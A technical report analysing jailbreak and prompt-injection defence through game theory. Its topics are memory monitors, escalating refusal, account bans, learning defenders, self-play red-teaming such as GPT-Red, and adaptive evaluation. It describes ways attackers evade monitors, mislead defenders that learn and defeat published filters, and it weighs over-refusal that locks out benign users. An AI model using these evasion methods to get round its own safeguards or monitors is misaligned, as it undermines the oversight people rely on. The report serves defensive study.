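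A stronger attacker succeeded 25% of the time. It could read both the memory and the judge's reasons, and it used a more capable model to rewrite its messages. In one case, it read what the memory had recorded about a confidential file and supplied an innocent explanation for each item in advance. The system accepted the story because nothing in the record contradicted it. The paper doesn't cover jailbreaking, where this weakness would probably be worse. An agent's actions leave some facts that the defender can check, but a chatbot often has only the user's word about who they are and why they are asking. Keeping the record secret at least prevents the attacker from seeing what it needs to explain.

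Memory also takes computing power. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every turn processes 300 turns over a 24-turn conversation, because 1 + 2 + … + 24 = 300. A monitor that updates a short record processes each turn only once, along with the record. ShadowMem used about 7,000 extra tokens per task, compared with 12,900 for the trained judge that reread everything.

Storing conversations also reduces users' privacy. In the running example, 99% of the stored histories would belong to people who have done nothing wrong, and some would contain questions about illness, debt or crime that the users would not want anyone to keep. Linking accounts makes the record more useful against attackers, but it also intrudes further on everyone else. A checklist like Magnet's reveals less than full transcripts, but a leaked tick beside a weapon component could still harm an innocent person,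 who would find it hard to dispute once the conversation behind it was gone.

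## When does escalating refusal help?

Under an escalating refusal policy, the defender remembers suspicious turns and becomes stricter as they add up, and may eventually end the session or close the account. The defender treats these turns as evidence about who is asking, and also penalizes them, which gives users a reason to avoid them.

### Trigger strategies

In game theory, a player using a trigger strategy cooperates until the other player breaks the rules, then punishes them. Under the grim trigger, a single violation ends cooperation for good. Under more forgiving versions, the player punishes for a limited time or only after a second violation.

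The threat works only if the other player cares enough about the future. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures this. A point in the next round is worth δ points now, so a player who is impatient or expects to leave soon has a low δ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, mutual cooperation pays 3 per round, mutual defection pays 1, and a player who defects alone gets 4. Against a grim trigger, a defector gains 1 point now and loses 2 points in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

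2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,

which means δ ≥ 1/3. If the punishment lasts only one round, the defector loses 2δ, and δ must be at least 1/2. A forgiving trigger therefore needs a more patient opponent, but it does less damage when somebody sets it off by mistake.

The folk theorem, described earlier, extends this result to other repeated games whose players are patient enough. A stronger version uses only threats that the players would carry out. Neither version predicts which of the many possible outcomes will occur, and both assume that a player cannot leave the game and return under a new identity.

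### What a ban costs an attacker

Jailbreakers can often return under a new account after being banned. A ban deters them only if they value future access, the defender recognizes them when they return, and returning is expensive. Somebody who wants a single set of instructions doesn't need the account after getting them, so the defender has to penalize the failed attempts that come before. A fraudster who uses the model every day has more to lose from a ban.

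A ban sets an attacker back by the value of future access or the identity cost of getting a new account, whichever is smaller. If future access is worth 500 points to an attacker and the identity cost is 0.5 points, a ban takes away only 0.5 points.

Suppose each attempt subtracts 0.1 points from the attacker's payoff and succeeds 5% of the time. An attacker who already has an account needs 20 attempts on average, of which 19 fail. If half of the failures end in a ban, the attacker also needs an average of 9.5 new accounts.

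| Cost of a new account | Attempts | New accounts | Total cost of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 95 | 97 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.75 | 6.75 |

If a success is worth 100 points, the attacker still makes a small profit even with the expensive accounts. A new account would have to cost more than 10.3 points to deter this attacker. If an account costs 0.5 points, stricter enforcement hardly matters, because a ban after every failure would raise the attacker's total cost to only 11.5 points.

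Better filters make bans more effective. If they halved the chance of success to 2.5%, the attacker would need twice as many attempts and a little more than twice as many accounts. An account cost of about 5 points would then be enough to deter the attacker.

The defender can also make it harder to start over under a new identity by linking new accounts to old ones. SecurityBrief UK describes a case from February 2026 in which Anthropic used identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing to link accounts run by an AI lab. The lab was collecting training data rather than jailbreaking the model, but the same method could identify a banned jailbreaker who returns with a new email address and the same payment card.

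### Cheap pseudonyms

Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) studies cooperation among people who can change their names for free. In their model, members of a large online community meet at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Some leave after each round and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what a name has done, but nobody can tell a true newcomer from an old member with a new name. Players sometimes defect by mistake.

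If names are permanent, players can defect against anyone who misbehaved in the last round, and nearly everyone cooperates. With free name changes, a cheater escapes punishment by returning as a newcomer. The community could punish everybody after any defection, but then a single mistake would end cooperation for all. Limiting the length of the punishment does not help in a large community, where somebody makes a mistake in almost every round. A chatbot provider that tightened its refusals for all users after each attack would have the same problem, since among millions of users some attack is probably always under way.

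Letting established members sometimes defect against newcomers, who have to put up with it, does work. A member who cheats and changes names must go through this treatment again. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does substantially better in a large community with occasional mistakes. If a tenth of the members leave each round, this treatment loses about 5% of the value of full cooperation. Most of the burden falls on newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

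A chatbot provider could collect dues by giving new accounts lower limits or stricter refusals. In the running example, the defender loses 5,000 points without a defence, so even dues that deterred every attacker would be worthwhile only if they took less than about half a point from each of the 9,900 benign users.

An entry fee has the same effect as dues, but people value money differently. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a fee hurts a rich player a hundredth as much as it hurts a poor one, so a fee high enough to deter the rich keeps the poor out. The best compromise fee will often exclude some people and still fail to deter the richest. Similarly, a criminal group can pay more for accounts than most students can.

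Friedman and Resnick propose an identifier that each person can obtain only once. An intermediary checks who the person is and certifies one pseudonym, using a digital signature that keeps the intermediary from seeing which pseudonym it has certified. The person then has a single reputation to lose but stays anonymous. In the model, this restores nearly full cooperation whatever the players' wealth. A chatbot provider would still need someone to check identities, and an attacker could borrow or steal another person's identity.

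### What a false alarm costs an honest user

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of a benign user's turns, independently of one another. The chance of at least one false flag in a 20-turn conversation is 1 − 0.995^20, or 9.5%. If the first flag leads to irreversible refusal, the defender locks benign users out of almost one in ten conversations of that length.

The next table compares this rule with three milder ones. The last column shows the loss across 9,900 benign users with one 20-turn conversation each, using the running example's loss of 1 point per refused turn.

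| Rule | Needless refusals per conversation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse only the flagged turn | 0.10 | 990 |
| Refuse flagged turns, and everything after a second flag | 0.13 | 1,260 |
| Refuse the flagged turn and the next three | 0.37 | 3,600 |
| Refuse everything after the first flag | 1.02 | 10,070 |

Irreversible refusal after one flag causes twice the loss of having no defence, even before counting any attacks that get through. The loss would be smaller if locked-out users opened a new session, but attackers could do that too.

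Waiting for a second flag reduces the share of benign conversations locked out from 9.5% to 0.45%, but it also helps the attacker in the account example. If the defender bans an account only after two flagged failures, the expected cost of a success falls from 97 to 47 points, and a new account has to cost 21.7 points instead of 10.3 to deter the attacker. Avoiding 95% of wrongful lockouts is usually worth roughly halving the attacker's expected cost, but this depends on false flags being independent, and the chemistry teacher's would not be.

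Letting old flags expire does not fully protect heavy users. Among benign users who send 1,000 messages a year, about a third will at some point have two flags at once, even if each flag expires after 20 turns. That share drops to about 0.5% if the monitor flags only 0.05% of benign turns, the same rate at which Cunningham and colleagues' system refused production traffic. A provider therefore needs a much more accurate monitor to close accounts than to refuse single messages.

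### A defence that never forgives

*THRD* uses the strictest rule in the table. It rates the risk of each turn from 1 to 5 and adjusts the rating based on earlier turns. If the adjusted rating is low, the model answers normally, and if it is medium, the model answers under extra safety instructions. If it is high, the system refuses that turn and then refuses every later turn without evaluating it. *THRD* justifies this on the grounds that later turns are probably part of the same attack and that each new evaluation would give the attacker another chance to evade detection.

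On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, the multi-turn attacks X-Teaming and Tempest succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time without a defence, and between 0.2% and 4.0% of the time with THRD. THRD also raised over-refusal on XSTest's harmless requests from 9.6% to 12.4% for Qwen and from 16.0% to 18.8% for Llama. Many of the mistaken refusals came from single words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process.

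Very little of THRD's protection comes from its irreversible refusal. In X-Teaming's attacks on Llama with HarmBench requests, THRD lowered the attack success rate from 86.7% to 1.6%. Removing only the irreversible refusal raised the rate to 5.2%, while removing only the analysis of earlier turns raised it to 26%.

The over-refusal figures leave out the rule's main drawback, the turns a user loses after a false alarm, because XSTest consists of single questions. As a rough estimate from the running example, lowering attack success by 3.6 percentage points in 20-turn conversations justifies irreversible refusal only if fewer than about one benign turn in 10,000 triggers it. The researchers concede that the rule may be too conservative for general-purpose systems and suggest a way for conversations to recover.

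### Partial answers

A defender can also give a partial answer before it refuses. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to rate eight chatbot replies each. The replies included bare refusals, refusals with a reason, redirections to a safer topic, partial answers and full answers. The partial answers gave general information without usable details and did not mention the omission.

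Participants liked full answers best, but partial answers provoked less than half as much negative reaction as bare refusals. They played users with either an innocent or a harmful motive, and the motive made almost no difference to their ratings. The ratings depended most on whether the reply matched their expectations. The researchers also tested nine language models, which seldom gave partial answers, perhaps because reward models used in training often ranked partial answers below every kind of refusal.

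The participants all lived in the United States. They saw only one prewritten reply to each question, so the study can't show how people feel after several vague answers in a row. It also didn't measure how much partial answers help an attacker, who could collect several of them. As with decoys, a benign user who gets a partial answer may not realize they should look elsewhere.

In the running example, a monitor flags 80 attackers and 495 benign users. If a refusal loses one point per benign user and a partial answer loses half a point, giving all flagged users partial answers instead of refusals saves about 248 points. Partial answers are better overall only if each does less than about 6% of the harm of a full answer. They therefore suit topics where the danger lies in a few specific details that the model can leave out.

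### What providers do now

Both OpenAI and Anthropic escalate their penalties. OpenAI can warn a user, suspend the account temporarily or close it permanently, and the user can appeal each decision. It lists attempts to bypass safeguards among the grounds for a warning. Discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself lead to permanent closure. When OpenAI detects problematic content, it typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and it bans accounts for egregious behaviour only "in a very limited set of circumstances". Human reviewers see some flagged content, and OpenAI considers the severity of a violation and any earlier ones when choosing a penalty.

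On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced a violence-prevention policy that escalates across sessions. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be more conservative with information that could be misused when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. It will also be able to end a chat if someone appears to be fixating on violence. After several such chats, OpenAI may pause the account, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). A pause is a forgiving trigger because the user eventually gets the account back.

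Human investigation is slower and more expensive, so OpenAI reserves its in-depth reviews for a limited subset of cases with signs of serious real-world harm. In the running example, at the earlier rate of 0.2 points per review, checking all 944 benign conversations that a single false flag locks out would use about 190 points, far less than the 10,070 points lost to the lockouts. But a review that takes days would not help someone who needed an answer the same day.

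Anthropic has let some Claude models end abusive conversations since August 2025, mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. This does little to stop a jailbreaker, because the user can immediately start a new chat or edit an earlier message (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). Account penalties matter more. Anthropic warns users whose prompts appear to violate its policies and may ban them for repeated violations. For customers who connect their own software to Claude, the warnings depend on how much violating behaviour Anthropic finds across the whole account.

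Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half, and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In the first half of 2026, 42,000 of 398,000 appeals succeeded, or about 11%, compared with about 3% in the previous six months.

We cannot tell from these figures how many bans were mistakes. Successful appeals amount to only 0.4% of bans, but many wrongly banned users may never have appealed. People with a good case are also more likely to appeal, so the 11% probably overstates the error rate. The bans cover many kinds of violation, such as opening an account from an unsupported country. They also count accounts rather than people, so one person who returns ten times may add ten bans. A large number of bans can therefore reflect strict enforcement, accounts that are easy to replace, or both.

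### Verified access

Providers can make accounts harder to replace by checking who owns them. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a few uses require a government-issued photo ID and possibly a live selfie. OpenAI runs a program that gives verified security researchers access to capabilities that it restricts for other users. It started the program because, as *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains, a request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from someone who wants to fix them or someone who wants to exploit them, and restricting everyone gets in the way of honest work.

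OpenAI says individual members also need a paid plan and a physical security key. An article on the website of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes such keys, argues that the keys make a compromised account much harder and more expensive to create, validate and resell.

Verified access strengthens the threat of punishment because the user has more to lose and finds it harder to start again. It also allows a milder penalty, since a provider could return a member who behaves suspiciously to ordinary access. Biometric Update reports in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* that OpenAI does this to members who do not set up a security key, and they can still use ChatGPT. Verified access has the same drawback that Friedman and Resnick found with entry fees. It excludes an honest researcher without the right documents or the money for a subscription,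 while a well-funded attacker may use somebody else's identity.

### Would the provider carry out the threat?

A provider that closes an account usually loses a customer, so attackers may doubt that it will do so. The following calculation, made for this report, uses the running example. After one flag, the odds that a user is malicious are 16 to 99, a probability of 14%. Suppose closing a malicious account prevents one jailbreak, which gains the provider 50 points, and closing a benign one loses it 100 points. Closing the flagged account then gains 7 points on average and loses 86. A provider that weighed these gains and losses in each case would leave the account open, and attackers who understood this would ignore the threat of closure.

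A second, independent flag multiplies the odds by 16 again, to 256:99, a probability of 72%. Closing the account would now save the provider 36 points and lose it 28, so the provider has a reason to do it. This is a good argument for escalating gradually, because the provider can credibly threaten a severe penalty only once it has enough evidence to want to impose it. Even then, the threat isn't credible if the account brings in more than about 8 points of future revenue.

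The threat of a ban also fails if attackers can easily return. If opening a new account lowers an attacker's payoff by only 0.5 points, the attacker loses little from a ban. Closing the old account also prevents almost no harm, so the provider would lose customers for little benefit.

As with other commitments, automatic enforcement and published figures make the threat to close accounts more credible. But Anthropic's totals don't separate free accounts from paid ones, so they are weak evidence that it would close a large customer's account. Free accounts are often the ones a provider can most easily afford to close, but their owners also lose the least.

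Threats of smaller penalties are easier to believe because a provider that suspends an account for a week, or withdraws only its access to sensitive capabilities, will probably keep most of the revenue from that account. An attacker who needs those capabilities still loses something, and a benign user who sets off the monitor by mistake can keep using the rest of the service during an appeal.

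## What happens when the defender learns from attacks and updates?

Closing an account doesn't change the model or its filters. On the longest time scale, the developer studies the attacks it has detected and releases a new version, which attackers then study. Each release is a new commitment that attackers can influence, because the developer bases it on their earlier actions.

### Learning the best commitment from attacks

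The earlier calculations of the best commitment assumed that the defender knows what attackers gain from each target. A developer who doesn't know this can try a policy, watch how attackers respond, and adjust the policy.

In the example with two review domains, an unreviewed attack is worth 4 to the attacker in the first domain and 1 in the second, and the developer should review the first domain 80% of the time. Suppose the developer doesn't know these values. It starts by reviewing each domain half the time and sees an attack on the first, so it raises the first domain's share to 75% and sees another. At 87.5% the attacker switches to the second domain, so the share at which the attacker switches must lie between 75% and 87.5%. By halving the range after each attack, the developer can find this threshold to within one percentage point in seven trials.

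The search is harder with many domains. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called Clinch, which keeps a range of possible values for how much the best schedule covers each domain. It tries a schedule from the middle of these ranges and sees which domain the attacker picks. The best schedule holds the attacker's payoff as low as possible, so it must cover that domain at least as much as the trial did. With less coverage, attacking the domain would give the attacker more than that minimum. Clinch can therefore raise the lower end of that domain's range after each attack. The number of trials grows roughly in proportion to the number of domains n, compared with n³ for the best earlier method.

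Clinch assumes that the attacker sees the policy before responding, but jailbreakers usually have to guess it from replies. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) studies a follower (here, the attacker) who can only forecast the strategy of the leader (the developer). The forecasts must be calibrated. For example, across all the rounds in which the follower forecasts a 70% chance of review, the actual chance must average about 70%. In the long run, the leader can still do as well per round as it would by committing openly to the best strategy against an informed follower, but no better. So if attackers' forecasts stay calibrated, a developer can't keep gaining by changing its policy to confuse them.

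### Why a patient attacker may hold back

All this assumes that attackers choose what is best for them in the current round. An attacker who expects the developer to learn from an attack may instead try to mislead the developer.

In this two-period example, made for this report, the developer reviews the two domains equally often in the first period. In the second, it gives 80% of its reviews to whichever domain the attacker chose in the first. The table shows the attacker's gain, which equals the developer's loss.

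| Attacker's plan | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the first domain at once | 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Attack the second domain, then the first | 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

The attacker gives up 1.5 points in the first period by holding back the attack it prefers. The developer then moves its reviews to the wrong domain, and the attacker gains an extra 2.4 points in the second period. Holding back is worthwhile if the attacker's discount factor δ is above 1.5/2.4, or about 0.63. The misled developer also does worse in the second period than if it had learned nothing, because splitting its reviews evenly would have limited its loss to 2.

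Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, show how much an attacker can gain from such deception. In their example, one guard protects two targets, and the defender loses 1 point from a successful attack on either. A success is worth 3 to the attacker at target A and 1 at target B. If the defender knows these values, it guards A three quarters of the time, which holds the attacker's expected payoff to 0.75 and the defender's expected loss to 0.25. If the attacker consistently behaves as though A were worth only 1, the defender learns to split the guard's time equally. The attacker's expected payoff then rises to 1.5 and the defender's expected loss to 0.5.

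One paper proves that an attacker can always do best by misleading the defender into a maximin strategy, which protects the defender against the worst possible attacker. The defender could have worked out this strategy without observing any attacks, so it gains nothing by learning from them.

The theorem leaves out what both sides gain or lose while the defender is learning. It also assumes that the attacker keeps up the pretence afterwards. An attacker who dropped it could gain more until the defender noticed. Real jailbreakers would also struggle to coordinate this pretence. If thousands of people attack a chatbot independently, each has little effect on the developer's beliefs about what attackers want. But a single attacker can keep a new method secret, and has a reason to if using it would lead the developer to block it.

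### Committing to a way of learning

The defender in this example is easy to manipulate because it always plays the strategy that looks best against the attacker it thinks it faces. Gan and colleagues suggest that the defender instead commit to a rule for turning what it learns into a strategy. For instance, it could always guard target B slightly less than seems optimal. An attacker who pretended to value both targets equally would then have to attack B to keep up the pretense, and would get only about 0.5.

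That rule stops the lie but leaves the defender worse off, according to a calculation made for this report. If the attacker behaves truthfully, the defender guards A 75% of the time and B 24%. The attacker slightly prefers B, so the defender loses 0.76 points, more than it would have lost to the lie. The defender needs a rule that makes honesty attractive to the attacker without losing this much. Gan and colleagues describe a fast way to compute the best rule when the attacker's type comes from a known list.

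In the simulations with random attackers, ignoring manipulation usually made very little difference, but it made a large difference when the attacker could pose as someone whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's. In that case, the best rule recovered much of what the defender would otherwise have lost. The rule can't help against an attacker whose interests really are exactly opposed, because that attacker has no reason to disguise them.

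### Reacting slowly

A developer can also discourage deception by waiting before it acts on what it learns, because even a patient attacker values later gains less than immediate ones.

Suppose the developer in the two-period example adjusts its schedule once, permanently, and the attacker's discount factor is 0.8. Misleading the developer still loses the attacker 1.5 points at the start, but now gains it 2.4 in every period after the adjustment. If the developer adjusts in the next period, those gains are worth 9.6 points to the attacker at the start. If the developer waits ten periods, they are worth only 1.3, less than the 1.5 lost, so the attacker does better to attack the first domain honestly. But by waiting, the developer keeps the even split for nine extra periods and loses an additional 1.2 points in each. An impatient attacker would have been honest anyway, so against one the developer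 loses those 10.8 points without any benefit.

Haghtalab and colleagues turn this idea into a general method in their 2022 paper. If the attacker can gain at most 1 point per round, everything that happens from D rounds onwards is worth at most δ^D/(1 − δ) to it now. A developer that ignores each response for D rounds therefore gives the attacker no reason to sacrifice more than that amount. To keep the sacrifice below ε, it is enough to wait

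D = (1/(1 − δ)) × ln(1/(ε(1 − δ)))

rounds, rounded up. For ε = 0.01, this is 70 rounds if δ = 0.9 and 922 if δ = 0.99. The attacker may still deviate slightly from its best response, so Clinch leaves a small margin for error whenever it raises a lower bound.

The simplest way to build in the delay is to run D copies of the learning method in turn, but this can multiply the loss from learning by D. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce the loss by collecting responses in batches and updating after each batch. In security games, the attacker's patience then adds a fixed amount per target to the total loss instead of multiplying it. This version requires the developer to know δ. Another version tries several guesses of δ at once, so the developer doesn't need to know it, but the guaranteed limit on the loss is higher.

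For jailbreaks, the main drawback is that a method the developer already knows about keeps working during the delay. If a round is one day, a developer facing attackers with δ = 0.99 would have to wait about two and a half years. No developer would leave a working route to weapon instructions open for that long to discourage attackers from manipulating what it learns. Delay suits slower decisions, such as how to divide reviewers among domains, where keeping the old schedule for another week does little harm. Even there, the theory assumes that the developer sees every attack, but a developer learns only from the attacks it detects.

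### Training an attacker in-house

A developer can avoid the problem of deception by training its own attacker. Training rewards this attacker for each success, so it gains nothing by withholding attacks, and the developer can respond to them as quickly as it likes. In self-play training, the attacker and defender learn at the same time by playing against each other.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* presents Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers the rewritten version. Each reasons privately before it acts. A judge model rewards the defender for safe answers and for refusing only harmful requests, and gives the attacker the opposite reward.

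Training both the attacker and the defender produced more varied attacks. When only the attacker learned, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic. When the defender learned too, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, presumably because the defender soon learned to resist any tactic that became common.

### Does self-play lead to a safe model?

By Self-RedTeam's theorem, the defender's replies are safe at a Nash equilibrium. The proof is that if a prompt drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could use it to hold the defender to the lowest reward, −1, while the defender could earn at least 0 by refusing everything.

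The proof treats the reply to each prompt as fixed, but language models' replies are usually partly random. Suppose the defender answers one prompt perfectly 60% of the time, for a reward of 1, and unsafely 40% of the time, for a reward of −1. Its average reward is 0.2. If the attacker's usual prompts give the defender an average of 0.2 or less, the attacker has no reason to switch to this one, so the unsafe replies can persist at equilibrium.

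*MAGIC* closes this gap by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium. A defender that gives the perfect answer to a prompt only 60% of the time doesn't meet this requirement, even if the attacker never sends that prompt, because it could improve by giving the perfect answer every time. Every reply the defender might give to a prompt must earn the highest reward available for that prompt. Since a refusal earns at least 0, each of these replies must also earn at least 0.

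Both proofs need the defender to be able to refuse. Self-RedTeam claims the same guarantee for a defender that must not refuse harmless requests, but that rule excludes the always-refusing defender that the proof needs. The proof would work again if some permitted defender refused every harmful request and answered every harmless one. In a gradual jailbreak, though, an attacker and a student may send identical messages, and no defender can then tell the two apart.

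The theorem also doesn't prove that training will reach an equilibrium, as the paper acknowledges. During training, the defender's rate of harmless replies settled near 100%. But the success rate of X-Teaming, an attack not used in training, fell only from 88% to 80% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 76% to 66% on a 14-billion-parameter one. The defender had apparently learned to resist an attacker that rewrites single messages, while the theorem's guarantee covers every possible prompt.

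### Separate models and different rewards

MAGIC uses separate models for attacker and defender, as does AdvGame, the method of Paulus and colleagues. *MAGIC* argues that training a single model in both roles gives it conflicting lessons. The method first teaches the attacker 20 ways of rewriting requests, then trains one side at a time while the other stays fixed. This only approximates the subgame-perfect equilibrium, which *MAGIC* describes as generally intractable to compute for a language model. In the paper's test of X-Teaming on the smaller Qwen model, the attack succeeded 94.9% of the time against the original model, 89.9% after Self-RedTeam training and 85.4% after MAGIC training.

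Much of MAGIC's gain from training the attacker was that the defender refused fewer harmless requests. A defender trained against a fixed attacker allowed 12.7% of attacks on the WildJailbreak test set, compared with 19.8% for the full method. But it answered only 81.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 94.5%. With the running example's penalties, the 7-point drop in attack success would have to be about 26 points to make the 13.3-point rise in refusals worthwhile.

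Paulus and colleagues give the two sides rewards that aren't exact opposites, for the reasons described earlier, and penalize each model for moving too far from its starting point. They argue that an idealized version of their game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium doesn't guarantee safe replies, because the penalty makes the defender keep some probability of every reply that the original model could give. If a safe reply earns one point more than an unsafe one, then at the penalty weight of 0.1 used in their experiments, the odds of the unsafe reply relative to the safe one fall by a factor of about 22,000 (e^10).

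AdvGame was much harder to attack than Self-RedTeam with two of the three methods in the next table. The table shows attack success rates on the smaller Qwen model.

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

PAIR and TAP generate attacks in ordinary sentences and revise them based on the target model's replies. GCG uses the model's internals to compute unreadable strings. Paulus and colleagues trained AdvGame only against readable attacks, which may explain why it did no better than Self-RedTeam against GCG.

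Other experiments with AdvGame suggest that learning from an adapting opponent is only part of the explanation for its results. The full method reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak's attacks from 69.6% to 8.5%. The rate was 16.6% with an attacker that did not learn to jailbreak, 30.8% when the judge scored replies one at a time instead of comparing two, and 49.5% when the training conversations came from the models' latest versions instead of a moving average of recent ones. The average probably helps by preventing each side from overreacting to its opponent's latest move. This is also a kind of slow reaction, although the training attacker isn't trying to deceive anyone.

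### GPT-Red

OpenAI took self-play to a much larger scale in July 2026. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker model trained with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of its main models. GPT-Red mostly practises prompt injection, both the indirect kind described earlier and direct injection, in which users try to override the developer's instructions in their own messages. It can send the defender a trial attack, observe what happens, and revise the attack before submitting a final version.

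The researchers tested the value of this feedback with a model that had not been trained as an attacker. The model made the same number of queries either independently or in sequence, using previous results to inform each new query. Sequential queries succeeded more often, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. An evaluation that only repeats independent attempts will therefore underestimate an attacker who learns.

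In the first experiments, GPT-Red's predecessors faced a single defender and often settled on a narrow range of attacks. Against several defenders, each strong against different attacks, the attacker learned to probe for the weaknesses of the one it faced. When the researchers trained an early version against nine fixed defenders, many of the attacks that worked on one defender failed on the others. A population of defenders resembles a mixed strategy, except that this attacker could find out which defender it was facing.

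In a controlled self-play run, attack success rose when the attacker found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist it. Such a contest could cycle, as it did in the scrutiny game, if each side forgot old lessons while learning new ones. To check for this, Wallace and colleagues tested attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages. Later attackers were almost always better against every defender, including the early ones, so the attacker was improving overall and not just adapting to its current opponent. The defender's resistance to attacks outside its training also rose fairly steadily, and ended higher than when it had trained against a fixed attacker.

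OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a model that preceded GPT-6 Astra. The table compares several tests of the result.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red making new attacks in the scenarios of a 2025 competition | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Attacks written by people for that competition | None succeeded |
| Strong attacks and types of task withheld from training | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
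| One hard class of attacks found by GPT-Red | The model resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The different results partly reflect how the researchers chose the attacks. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set and tested it on the stronger half, so the test attacks were unusually difficult. The people in the competition had been attacking older models and could not adapt to GPT-5.6. The figure of under 4% comes from an attacker that could adapt, but the model had trained on that attacker's earlier work. An attacker with an unfamiliar approach might do better. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 also differ in more than their training against GPT-Red, so the last row does not isolate the effect of that training.

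GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation first, then achieved all three of its assigned goals on the real machine, including changing a price and cancelling another customer's order. An attacker with a good copy of the defender can make its failed attempts on the copy, which leaves the real defender few to remember or punish and its developer few to learn from.

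These results are less informative about jailbreaking. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks and on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, and that they plan to add more. The defender's reward also differs between the two problems. In prompt injection, the defender earns its reward by resisting the attack and completing a legitimate task, so refusing everything would fail. In GPT-Red's jailbreak exercises, the defender tries to minimize a score for harmful content, which it could do by refusing every request. The developer has to give the defender a separate reason to be helpful, and OpenAI does so by also training the model on a wide range of ordinary tasks.

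## What should a jailbreak evaluation measure when the attacker can adapt?

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 gave attack success rates (ASRs) from zero to nearly 50%, depending on which attacks the testers used. Testers should try to estimate what a best-responding attacker could achieve within a stated budget, but most published tests measure something that is easier to estimate.

### Who moves last

Let A(d, a) be the ASR of attack a against defence d. For any lists of defences and attacks,

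max over a of min over d of A(d, a) ≤ min over d of max over a of A(d, a).

On the left side of the inequality, the attacker commits to an attack and the defender then picks the best defence against it. On the right side, the defender commits first and the attacker responds. University of Michigan's *Minimax theorems* explains that the inequality means going second is an advantage for either player. For every attack a and defence d, the best defence against a allows at most A(d, a), and the best attack on d achieves at least A(d, a). The attacker therefore can't secure more by going first than by going second.

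In the scrutiny game, the left side is 30% and the right side is 50% if neither player randomizes. If both players use their best mixtures, both sides are 40% and it doesn't matter who chooses first. But a developer can work out such a mixture only for attacks it has thought of.

Testing against a fixed set of attacks is equivalent to having the attacker move first, because the developer can train on the set and adjust the defence until the score looks good. The next table shows how misleading that score can be in the scrutiny game, again without randomization.

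| What the test measures | ASR |
|---|---|
| The best defence against one fixed attack, the disguised message | 10% |
| The best defence against the hardest fixed attack | 30% |
| The best defence when the attacker responds to it | 50% |
| Scrutinizing messages when the attacker responds | 70% |

Each attack a tester tries gives only a lower bound on what the attacker's best response would achieve, so testing can show that a defence is weak but not that it is strong.

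Researchers made this point about image classifiers years ago. *Machine vs Machine* (2017) treats attack and defence as a leader-follower game and calls it a fallacy to evaluate either as a static problem. Its minimax defence was more robust overall than the alternatives, but remained partly vulnerable to attacks outside the class it was designed for. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues add in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that an attack procedure that ignores the defender's model only produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on.

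### Twelve defences that looked strong

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this problem in language models. It attacked 12 published defences, choosing and tuning an attack for each, and achieved ASRs above 90% against most of them. The original papers had reported ASRs near zero for most of these defences. The automated attacks proposed inputs, scored the results and used the scores to improve the next proposals. The table shows some of the results.

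| Defence | How it works | ASR of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasizes the user's real task | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized safety instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
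| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | 71% |

On fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had allowed as few as 1% to succeed, and MetaSecAlign 2%.

Another defence, MELON, relies partly on secrecy. It runs the model a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions. The defence was weak even with secrecy, since an attacker who knew nothing about this check succeeded 76% of the time. An attacker who knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95% of the time.

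More than 500 people also competed to beat the defences. For each case in a selected subset, at least one participant succeeded, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of those cases.

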